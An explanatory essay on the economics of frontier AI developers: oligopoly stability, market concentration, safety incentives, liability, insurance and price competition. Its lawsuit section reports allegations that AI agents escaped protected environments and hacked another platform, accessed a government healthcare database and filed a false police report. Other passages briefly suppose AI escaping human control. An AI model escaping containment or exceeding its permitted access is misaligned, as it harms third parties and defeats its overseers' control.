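# Safety in a Stable Oligopoly of Frontier AI Developers

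## Is the market for frontier AI a stable oligopoly?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the time. In late 2026 the best known are Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok), with several Chinese companies close behind. Training such a model takes so much compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on) that few organisations can pay for it. These companies also decide how much to invest in safety, which includes testing models before release, researching how to control them, and forgoing revenue when they hold a model back. Industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies markets with few sellers, has tools for predicting these decisions.

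An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each must consider how the others will react. A wheat farmer can ignore what the farmer next door charges, but before OpenAI cuts the price of a model, it has to consider whether Anthropic will follow. An oligopoly is stable if its few leading firms persist, few new firms enter successfully, and no firm becomes a monopoly.

Economists predict behaviour in such markets by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose two developers each have a new model ready, and each can release it now or test it for another month. If both test, each earns $10 billion. If both release now, each earns $8 billion, because faults in the models reduce sales. If only one tests, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $13 billion. Whatever the rival does, a developer earns more by releasing now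 (13 against 10, or 8 against 4), so both release and earn $8 billion each instead of $10 billion. These figures are invented, and with some other figures both would test. Much of the disagreement about competition and AI safety is about which figures are realistic.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than whoever made it. If a developer releases a voice-cloning model and scammers use it to steal from pensioners, the developer does not bear the pensioners' losses. A firm that cares only about profit will spend too little on preventing such losses.

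Real developers may care about more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose. But it still has to earn enough to pay for its compute, so the profit motive is a sensible place to start.

### Three kinds of harm

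How strongly that motive pushes a developer towards safety depends on who gets hurt.

Customer harm falls on the buyer of the product. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks by itself, might delete the database of the company using it. The buyer can demand a lower price or switch to a competitor, so the developer has a commercial reason to prevent such accidents.

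Third-party harm falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. For example, a criminal might use a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, forcing the hospital to turn patients away. The hospital never bought anything from the developer, so it can't respond by taking its business elsewhere. The harm affects the developer only if a court makes it pay or its reputation suffers.

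A shared catastrophe is a disaster that destroys the profits of every developer, whichever one caused it. One example would be an AI system that escaped human control and did enough damage to end the whole industry, or worse. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned its future shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The threat of such a disaster gives a developer some motive for care, but not enough, because the developer would lose only its own profits. With four developers of equal size, each would bear a quarter of the industry's loss and a tiny part of everyone else's, while paying the full cost of its own precautions.

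### Why so few firms reach the frontier

A fixed cost stays the same however many customers a firm serves. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe AI models as a classic case of high fixed costs and low running costs. A developer pays once to train a model and again, much less, to adapt it to each use; after that, answering one more question is cheap. In the first half of 2026, for example, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on running its models for customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A rival with half the customers and the same ambitions would save perhaps half the cost of running its models but would still have to spend as much on research and future models. Its cost per customer would therefore be higher, which is why the larger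 firm has an economy of scale. Developers also benefit from economies of scope, because one model can write code, check contracts and plan holidays, which spreads the cost of training over all these uses.

Compute is also scarce. Korinek and Vipra report that leading labs had roughly quadrupled the compute behind their top models every year for fifteen years, and that Nvidia had an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre AI chips in early 2024. Large buyers get better terms. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had to buy some capacity at short notice in the third quarter of 2026 and told investors that this "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. A newcomer without the credit to sign multi-year deals would pay that higher price for all its compute while trying to catch up. It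 would also have trouble hiring, because researchers like to work where the compute is, and Korinek and Vipra therefore expect entrants to pay a premium to lure them away.

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, doubt that secret know-how protects the leading AI developers. They use a distinction that the economist David Teece drew in 1986 between control over an innovation and control over the complementary assets a firm needs to make money from it, such as factories or distribution. Ideas in AI are hard to keep secret. After the parameters of Meta's Llama model leaked online in March 2023, outside groups produced a string of improved versions within weeks, and by the end of that year close to 30% of the language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. The complementary assets are much harder for rivals to obtain. They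 include compute, the infrastructure for serving millions of users, private training data and user feedback. Azoulay and colleagues therefore predict a highly concentrated market in which newcomers mostly build applications on other companies' models. They also list expertise in safety and governance among these assets. Incumbents that have already built testing systems may satisfy regulators sooner and win public trust more easily, so spending on safety can itself raise the cost of entry.

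All this might fade as the market grows, since a bigger market has room for more firms. But some markets stay concentrated even as they grow, and the economist John Sutton explained why in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991).

Begin with a fixed cost that no firm can influence. Let *S* be the total that customers spend in a year, *N* the number of firms and *F* the fixed cost that each must pay. In a standard model of competition between identical firms, each earns *S*/*N*² before fixed costs. Firms enter until this just covers *F*, which gives

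*N* = √(*S*/*F*).

With *S* at $160 billion and *F* at $10 billion, four firms fit. If the market grows tenfold and *F* stays put, twelve fit.

Now let firms buy quality with their fixed spending. The larger the market, the more a firm gains by outspending its rivals on a better product. They all spend more, and the growth goes into bigger research budgets instead of making room for newcomers. In the simplest version, a product that is 1% better requires a fixed cost that is β% higher. Each firm raises its quality until another dollar of fixed spending brings in only a dollar of profit. Combining that with the entry condition gives

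(*N* − 1)²/*N* = β/2.

In this model, the number of firms that survive does not depend on the size of the market. If β is 4.5 (chosen for easy arithmetic, not as an estimate for AI), four firms survive in a market of $160 billion, each with fixed costs of $10 billion. In a market of $1.6 trillion, four firms still survive, each with fixed costs of $100 billion.

Frontier AI looks like a market of this sort. Developers can use scaling laws to predict how much a model will improve with more compute, so spending more does buy quality. Korinek and Vipra describe the same two forces. Rising costs reduce the number of firms that a market of a given size can support, while market growth increases it, and they could not tell which effect would be larger. Sutton's account suggests that the two will roughly keep pace, because firms spend more when there is a larger market to win. This assumes that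 customers will leave a good model for a better one. If most buyers came to find last year's model good enough, outspending competitors would no longer be profitable, and the market could support more firms.

### How concentrated the market is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000. Four firms with 25% each score 4 × 625 = 2,500, while four firms with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 4,900 + 300 = 5,200, so markets with the same number of firms can have different scores. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it, which is four for the equal split and slightly fewer than two for the unequal one. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

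The most useful recent market shares are probably those in *2026* (2026), an annual report on business use of AI by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. They cover what businesses pay to call AI models from their own software. Anthropic took 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The squared shares sum to 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067, and the remaining 5% can add at most 25, so the market is about as concentrated as one with two and a half equal firms. A year earlier the shares were 40%, 27% and 21%, which gives an index of roughly 2,800, equivalent to about three and a half equal firms. Over the same year, total business spending on AI grew more than fivefold. Rising concentration in such a fast-growing market is consistent with Sutton's argument but not with the simple fixed-cost model, although one year is hardly a test.

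Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, which is a reason to look for other figures. Its survey was also fairly small, covering nearly 400 business decision-makers, all American, according to a Chinese newspaper's summary of the findings, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). Two other sources rank the firms differently. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, to count how many of Ramp's customers pay each developer. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports a survey asking firms which platform they mainly build their AI agents on; 162 named one.

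| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of business spending on model access, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% | – |
| Ramp customers paying the developer, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | – | 6.3% |
| Firms naming it their main agent platform, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% | – |

Many firms pay more than one developer, so the Ramp figures are not market shares. The three percentages add up to 91.7%, while only 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid any AI company. No one can therefore compute an index from them, but they show Anthropic and OpenAI much closer together than Menlo Ventures' figures do. On agent platforms, Anthropic is a distant third.

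Sources also disagree about the trend. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the index for AI model services fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34% and the Chinese company DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% within eighteen months. The paper calls this moderately concentrated, which fits the agencies' older threshold of 2,500, but under the 2023 guidelines the market is still highly concentrated. The customers in this data must differ from Menlo Ventures' American businesses, which put only 4% of their spending into all freely downloadable models, including DeepSeek's. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) counts business relationships instead of money and also finds the supply of models fairly concentrated, adding that weighting by revenue would probably raise the figure. It is hard to find a measure by which this market is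 not an oligopoly, but who leads it and whether it is becoming more concentrated depend a lot on which customers are counted.

### Will the same firms stay on top?

Sutton's argument is about how many firms there will be, not which ones, so a market could have four leaders every year even if the group changed each year.

The group of leading developers has been fairly stable so far. In November 2024, Korinek and Vipra listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic as the four labs with the highest-rated models. Two years later, the same four lead the American industry, though xAI is now part of SpaceX. Several smaller developers gave up before or during those two years. Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff in March 2024 in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal, and Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra suspect that these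 companies had realized the market could support only a few frontier developers.

Spending commitments have since made the market harder to enter. Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in future purchases and leases, mostly for compute, in the version of its share prospectus filed on November 10, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due within twelve months of the end of September and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030; nearly all the rest runs from 2031 to 2045. A challenger would need lenders and chip suppliers to back it on roughly that scale. Anthropic cannot easily leave the market, because it owes some of the money whether or not it uses the capacity.

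The same commitments endanger the firm that made them. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized, slightly less than the coming year's bill, so its revenue has to grow to cover what it owes. Kahn notes that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with limited or no notice, and that as of June the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has described the risk of buying too little compute and losing customers to competitors, and the risk of buying too much and being unable to pay for it. He said that the company plans around a scenario near the pessimistic end of its forecasts. If he has still overestimated demand, the oligopoly could suddenly shrink from four firms to three.

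The order among the leaders changes often. At the end of 2023 OpenAI's models, sold by OpenAI itself and by Microsoft, brought in 69% of all spending on generative AI. Three years later, Menlo Ventures' figures put OpenAI second to Anthropic, a company founded in 2021. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", pointing to Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. On November 30 customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That is only one day on one platform, but it does not suggest a settled market. Ordinary users do not seem settled on one service either. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237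 people who use AI chat services, found that they commonly use two or three at the same time.

Entry is possible for the very rich. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within seventeen months its model ranked among the top three. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign of how open the frontier is to anyone prepared to pay. Its successor, SpaceXAI, still has a small share of business customers, but the share of Ramp's customers paying it rose from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October. Kharazian expects a three-way race soon, with more pressure on prices. But a start-up can't enter this market with just a good idea, so it remains an oligopoly that occasionally gains a fourth or fifth large developer.

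Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are a more serious challenge. If the best of them trail the best closed models by about three months, they are nearly as good for most purposes. They are also much cheaper. In Menlo Ventures' data, as reported by 岳, a million tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies bill) cost $0.13 on average from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one. If a nearly equal product is available at about a fifth of the price, why do the leaders still have customers?

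Developers of closed models receive nearly all the money. Open models handled 19% of American businesses' usage in 2026, up from 11%, but took 4% of spending, down from 6%. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) attributes much of this to switching costs, such as chat histories and personal settings that are hard to move between providers. It cites data from OpenRouter, where closed models handled about 80% of the traffic in mid-2025 although open ones reached some 90% of their performance. But this seems to be evidence against the switching-cost explanation, because switching is easiest on OpenRouter. Customers who stayed with closed models there were more likely paying for the last 10% of performance. If so, the leaders will keep their position as long as some customers highly value each improvement in capability, even if open models stay only three months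 behind. Customers do switch when the saving is large enough. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

Azoulay and colleagues had hoped that one "rogue" giant, and they had Meta in mind, might keep the market open by giving its models away. Chinese companies now fill that role. Their models received 89% of American businesses' spending on open models in 2026, compared with 7% for Meta's Llama. How far open models lag behind the leading ones therefore depends partly on decisions in China about which models to release, and those decisions could change.

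The largest threat to stability comes from AI that does AI research. A lab with better models than its competitors can use them to build the next generation faster, which widens its lead and speeds up the generation after that. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. If each advance is much more difficult than the last, the extra research help only keeps the leader progressing, and followers who copy its published or leaked ideas stay close. If the difficulty rises slowly, one lab can pull far enough ahead to gain a monopoly.

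Even if the lag were only three months, that would be less reassuring in the second case than it sounds, because customers care about how much less capable the open-weight models are. If automated research made everyone's progress five times as fast, three months would contain what used to be fifteen months of improvement. The open-weight models could stay three months behind while the gap in capability grew much larger.

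In June 2026 Anthropic stated that AI systems which design and train their own successors did not yet exist, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" (Fortune, 2026). The company has also staked its business on such systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads its prospectus as a plan to automate its own research, with the claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. This suggests that Anthropic expects one developer to pull ahead of the others. On the evidence of prices, costs and market shares alone, a lasting oligopoly of three to five firms is the best guess. The main reason to doubt that guess is the feedback loop of AI systems building their successors, about which past market shares provide almost no evidence.

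### Why it matters whether the rivalry lasts

A firm that expects to be in business for a long time has more to lose from a disaster. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and each year has a 90% chance of still being among the leaders the next. Ignoring interest, its expected future profits are 10 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = $90 billion. If the chance is only 50%, they are $10 billion. Now suppose skipping a round of tests would save the developer $1 billion but add a 2% risk of an accident that would finish the company. The extra risk costs $1.8 billion in expected profit in the stable market, so the developer runs the tests, but only $0.2 billion in the unstable one, so it skips them. The calculation covers only accidents that hurt the firm that caused them, so it is more reassuring about harm to customers than about harm to outsiders.

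Developers that will still be competing next year can also respond to each other's decisions, so each has a reason to consider how the others will react before cutting corners on safety.

Both effects are weaker in a race with a final prize. If the first lab to automate its research takes the whole market, a lab that spends an extra month on testing gives up a month's revenue and some of its chance of winning. Labs that lose have no future profits to protect, however careful they were, and nobody gets a later chance to reward restraint or punish the lack of it. Anthropic seems to be preparing for both a stable oligopoly and a winner-take-all race. It has signed for computing capacity into the 2040s, as a firm would if it expected to have customers and competitors for another two decades, and it has told investors that it will fall behind unless it automates its own research.

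## How much safety do customers and courts reward?

Customers will pay more for a coding agent that is less likely to delete their database. A profit-seeking developer will therefore spend on preventing such accidents until another dollar of spending brings in less than a dollar of revenue. This often produces too much or too little safety, even when customers bear all the harm, because what a developer can earn from safety differs from what that safety is worth to its customers.

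### The marginal buyer and the average buyer

The economist Michael Spence explained one reason in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). Suppose a developer sells a million subscriptions, all at the same price, and an extra round of testing would cost it $30 million a year. The average customer would pay $50 a year for the added safety, so the testing is worth $50 million to customers as a group. But the marginal customers, who would cancel if the price rose at all, would pay only $20 for it. The developer can raise its price by $20 without losing them. That brings in $20 million, so it doesn't run the tests. (It could charge more and let some customers go, but if its old price was already the most profitable one, this would gain it little or nothing.)

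If the two figures were swapped, the marginal customer would pay $50 and the average customer $20. The developer would then supply too much safety, because it would earn $50 million from tests that cost $30 million and are worth only $20 million to its customers.

Let *P*(*x*, *s*) be the price at which *x* customers will buy a product with safety *s*. The developer weighs the cost of a little more safety against *x* · ∂*P*/∂*s*, which is the number of customers times what the marginal customer would pay for the improvement. The true benefit to customers is *x* times the average amount they would pay for it.

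Whether an AI developer is more likely to overinvest or underinvest in safety depends on who its marginal customers are. If hospitals and banks are hesitating because they fear mistakes, while start-ups will buy anyway, the marginal customer cares more about safety than the average one, and the developer will overinvest. If the marginal customers are casual users who could easily do without a chatbot, while committed customers run important systems on the model, the developer will underinvest. Negotiating a separate price with each large customer reduces the problem, since a hospital can then pay for the safety it wants. As Spence pointed out, a regulator would have difficulty setting the right level because market prices reveal little about how much the average customer values safety.

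Customers also have to know how safe a model is before they will pay for safety. If they can only find out after buying, the seller's main reason to take care is to keep a price premium that it would lose after an accident.

### Rivalry among the companies that use AI

Many customers of frontier developers are businesses with their own competitors, which affects how much safety they want. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider of an AI model and several companies that build it into competing products. One example is a group of travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation, while the provider suffers no direct loss.

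The provider starts by deciding how much safety data to collect and train on. Each agency then bargains with it over the fee for using the model. After that, the agencies can add safety training with their own data, and finally they compete, each choosing how much to sell. An agency's cost per sale is

*a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and *b* sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The amount of the provider's safety data is *n*, and the amount of the agency's own is *k*. The exponent β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the effective amount of data halves the avoidable accident costs. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1, because the provider's general data is less relevant to travel than the agency's own. If ρ is ½, 10,000 of the provider's examples reduce accidents as much as 100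 of the agency's.

An agency that reduces its accident costs can sell more, and some of the extra sales come from its rivals. That number depends on substitutability, γ, which is 0 if travellers see the agencies' products as unrelated and close to 1 if they see them as nearly identical. In the table, one of three agencies improves its safety enough to raise the three agencies' combined profit by $1, before the cost of the safety work. The figures follow from Tsoy's formulas.

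| Substitutability | Agency that invests | Its two rivals together | All three agencies | Travellers | Agencies and travellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +$1.67 | −$0.67 | +$1.00 | +$1.00 | +$2.00 |
| 0.9 | +$2.64 | −$1.64 | +$1.00 | +$1.40 | +$2.40 |

At 0.5, the agency's incentive to invest is 5/3 of the level that would maximize joint profit, because it ignores its rivals' losses. But it also ignores travellers' larger gain from lower prices, so its incentive of $1.67 is below the $2 that the improvement is worth to agencies and travellers together. At 0.9, the agency takes so many sales from its rivals that their losses exceed the travellers' gains, and it invests more than would be best for agencies and travellers combined.

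With *m* agencies, the investing agency gains (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) for each dollar of joint profit, while agencies and travellers together gain (3 + γ(*m* − 1))/2. The agency's own gain is the larger of the two when

γ²(*m* − 1) + γ > 2.

With two agencies, no value of γ is enough. With three, γ has to be above about 0.78. With ten, 0.42 is enough, because there are more rivals to take sales from.

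Safety data grows less than proportionally with the incentive. If β is 1, the total safety data behind an agency's chatbot grows with the square root of the incentive, so an incentive of 5/3 produces about 29% more data than an incentive of 1. Competition can also reduce safety in absolute terms, because each agency sells less and so has lower accident costs to save. For three agencies at a substitutability of 0.5, the incentive is about a quarter lower than if their products were unrelated. They invest more than they would if they set their safety budgets jointly, but less than if they weren't competing.

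### What the provider can charge for safety

The provider earns a return on safety only through its fees, which it negotiates after it has paid for its safety data. Each agency gives up only part of what the data saves it. Suppose the provider wins half of the savings, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is ½. If the agencies also do some safety work of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximize the industry's total profit. It collects even less if it charges per token, because that also discourages the agencies from selling. As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety data, but each bargains separately, after the provider has collected it.

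The provider can also invest more than would maximize joint profit if the agencies do no safety training themselves, compete fiercely and give it a large share of the savings, because it is selling each agency an advantage over the others. But underinvestment seems to be the more common worry in practice. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. This suggests that customers don't pay the full value of such testing.

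Tsoy covers markets with several providers, like frontier AI, only briefly in an appendix. Providers first match with agencies, and each agency can then threaten to switch to another provider. The threat lowers fees but doesn't change safety investment, because the fee doesn't affect the value of an additional unit of safety. Switching must have some cost, or providers would compete away all their profits and leave the market. The option of using an open-weight model also lowers fees, but an agency that adopts one generally ends up with less safety because it loses the benefit of the provider's safety training.

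The number of developers could still matter despite this result. In the appendix, providers find their customers before they choose how much to invest, so no provider can win a customer by being safer, which is the main way rivalry between developers might help. The appendix also seems to overlook an economy of scale that safety training shares with the rest of training. In the main model, the return on the provider's data grows with the number of agencies it serves. If four providers split the agencies equally, each has a quarter as many customers to pay for its safety data as a single provider would. With ρ at ½, each would collect one-sixteenth as much data, which would do a quarter as much good.

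The model also leaves out catastrophes, covering only errors common enough for scaling laws to describe. It assumes that AI gives no agency a big enough advantage to drive the others out of business. Its main measure of welfare counts profits and what travellers gain from their purchases, but not the direct harm they suffer in accidents. An agency that seems to overinvest at 0.9 might therefore be investing too little.

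In another appendix, Tsoy adds this harm and finds that it can raise or lower the best level of safety. Safer chatbots harm fewer travellers per booking, but they also lower the agencies' costs, which leads to more bookings and so more opportunities for accidents. If training can prevent most accidents, the drop in harm per booking outweighs the rise in bookings, and more safety is better.

### Making developers pay for harm to outsiders

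People who aren't a developer's customers have to rely mostly on liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes. Suppose criminals could use a model to do $200 million of damage to a hospital, and an extra test would cut the yearly chance of this from 2% to 1%. The test would save the hospital $2 million a year on average and cost the developer $1 million. Without liability, the developer gains nothing from the test and skips it. If a court would make the developer pay for all the damage, the $2 million saving would go to the developer instead, so it would run the test.

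In Tsoy's model, if the law moves an existing liability from the businesses that use an AI system to its developer, the developer raises its fees to match and everyone invests as before. In practice, it can still matter who is liable, because a small business may be unable to pay. Developers already take on some of their customers' liabilities by contract. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit.

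Creating new liability, rather than shifting it from one party to another, affects safety in two ways. It makes each accident more expensive, which encourages care. It also makes the business less profitable, leaving fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety work. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most accidents.

All this assumes that the victim can prove the model's role. The Institute for Law & AI points out that if an attacker uses AI to find a software flaw and write the malicious code, the victim and its insurer may never learn that AI was involved. If the hospital could prove the model's role in only one case in four, the test would save the developer $500,000 instead of $2 million, and the developer would skip it.

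For liability to encourage safety, the developer must also be able to pay for the damage. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to care about damage beyond that amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Suppose an AI disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion. A precaution that lowers the chance of the disaster by one in ten thousand saves society $1 billion on average but saves the developer only $100 million. A developer worth $10 billion would save only $1 million, which is an argument for having a few large developers instead of many small ones. But having large developers only partly solves the problem, and there would be no lawsuit after a disaster that killed most people.

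### Cases before the courts

American courts have not settled how far AI developers are liable. Most current cases concern harm to users. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families testing whether the law can hold a developer responsible for such deaths at all.

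Causation can be hard to prove even when a full record of the conversation exists. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports the parents' allegation that ChatGPT helped their daughter taper off her medication before she died. No court has yet tested whether stopping the drug contributed to her death.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued in June. The eight new suits mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about how safe its products were, and Iowa brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. If the states win, customers will have more reason to believe developers' safety claims, and a developer with a safer model will find it easier to charge for that safety.

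It is less clear how courts will treat harm to people who aren't a developer's customers. A woman is suing OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. If courts accept that argument, developers will have little financial reason to prevent crimes of this kind.

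The causal link is much more direct in a proposed class action by women depicted in sexual deepfakes, because Grok itself made the images. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a federal judge in California refused to pause the case or move it to Texas.

The broadest case is Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund, the consumer group Public Citizen and two other organizations filed in November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The plaintiffs allege that hundreds of AI agents escaped from their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked another company's online platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. They also cite an agent that gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and another that sent a false report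 to the Philadelphia police.

The plaintiffs are asking for an injunction, a court order to change what the companies do, rather than damages. That makes sense for harms larger than a developer could ever pay for, because an injunction doesn't depend on how much money the developer has.

Developers have already paid for one kind of third-party harm. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors, which EconoFact calls the largest copyright settlement in history. That is about eight days of revenue at the company's third-quarter 2026 rate. Lawsuits can cost a frontier developer a lot of money, but this one did not come close to bankrupting Anthropic.

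### Insurers are backing away

An insurer that charges careful companies less gives them a reason to be careful long before any lawsuit. But if it can't tell careful companies from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and insurance then weakens the incentive to be careful because the insurer pays for the accidents.

Many American insurers seem to want neither role. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurance policies, has written three exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to Verisk's description in Carrier Management (2026). Insurers must file such changes with state regulators. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, found that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from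 AI. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal (2026) that she expects rapid adoption, though nobody will know how widely insurers use the exclusions until policies come up for renewal.

Verisk wrote these exclusions for general liability policies, which ordinary businesses buy, so they affect developers' customers as well as developers. This could increase the demand for safety, raising *b* in Tsoy's formula. A travel agency without cover pays for its chatbot's accidents itself, so it should be willing to pay more for a safer model. Victims lose out when an uninsured company can't afford to compensate them.

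AI developers have little insurance for their size. In October 2025, Semafor reported that OpenAI had perhaps as much as $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its settlement with authors. Anthropic's insurance did not cover that whole settlement, according to Sellers. Since a developer pays most large claims out of its own funds, it has a strong financial reason to avoid them, at least up to the point of bankruptcy.

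Insurers are even less able to cover a catastrophe. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* gives two reasons: insurers set prices from records of past losses, which don't exist for extreme AI accidents, and one such accident could cost more than any single insurer's capital. According to the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, Anthropic's amended prospectus warns that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm.

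AI Frontiers proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Buyers receive interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Investors would demand a higher interest rate from a developer they thought more dangerous, which would put a price on its risk today. But investors would have no more loss data than insurers do, and the bonds would pay out only as much as investors had put in.

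### When one accident hurts every developer

A developer's reputation depends partly on its competitors. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that Anthropic has warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage Anthropic's business, even if its own models did no harm.

Suppose there are four equal developers and an accident causes customers to cut their spending by $6 billion. If customers blame only the developer responsible, it loses the whole $6 billion. A precaution that reduces the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $60 million to that developer. If customers can't tell the developers apart and lose trust in all four equally, each loses $1.5 billion. The same precaution is then worth only $15 million to the developer that pays for it, and the other $45 million of benefit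 goes to its rivals. Each developer is therefore tempted to save money on its own precautions and rely on the others to protect the industry's reputation.

If customers instead take their $6 billion to a competitor, the developer responsible for the accident still loses all of it, but the industry as a whole loses nothing. That developer therefore has a strong reason to be careful, and its rivals have a reason to publicize its accidents.

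Both reactions seem plausible for AI. A company whose coding agent deletes its database will probably try another developer's agent. But if an AI system escapes human control, voters and politicians may well turn against the whole industry. The lawsuits already show both patterns. Nine states have sued OpenAI alone, while the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund names five companies. Even so, the incidents in that complaint's opening paragraph involve only OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Air crashes provide a much longer record of how markets divide the blame.

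Developers free-ride much less when outsiders can compare their safety records. A developer more careful than its rivals therefore gains from rules that make every developer report its accidents publicly, and a careless one has good reason to oppose them.

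## Does price competition squeeze out spending on safety?

A developer that tests its models more thoroughly than its rivals has higher costs. If competition pushes prices down to the costs of the least careful developer, the more careful one has to cut back on testing or lose its customers, unless they can see the difference and will pay for it. If prices stay well above cost, the more careful developer can keep testing and accept a smaller profit. Two textbook models of pricing give different predictions about which will happen.

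### Undercutting with and without spare capacity

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed the more pessimistic model in 1883. In it, two firms sell identical products, each could serve the whole market, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Say an hour of AI work costs $10 to supply. If one developer charges $20, the other can charge $19.99 and take every customer. The first then drops to $19.98, and neither has a reason to stop until the price reaches $10. A developer that spent another 10 cents an hour on safety that customers couldn't see would have to charge $10.10 and would sell nothing.

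But undercutting is pointless for a firm that can't serve the customers it wins. Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, modelled two identical firms that first build capacity, then learn how much the other has built, and only then set prices. They end up charging the higher price that Antoine Augustin Cournot had derived in 1838 for firms that choose quantities. If customers will buy *q* units in total at a price of *a* − *q*, and each unit costs *b*, Bertrand's price is *b* and Cournot's is

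(*a* + 2*b*)/3.

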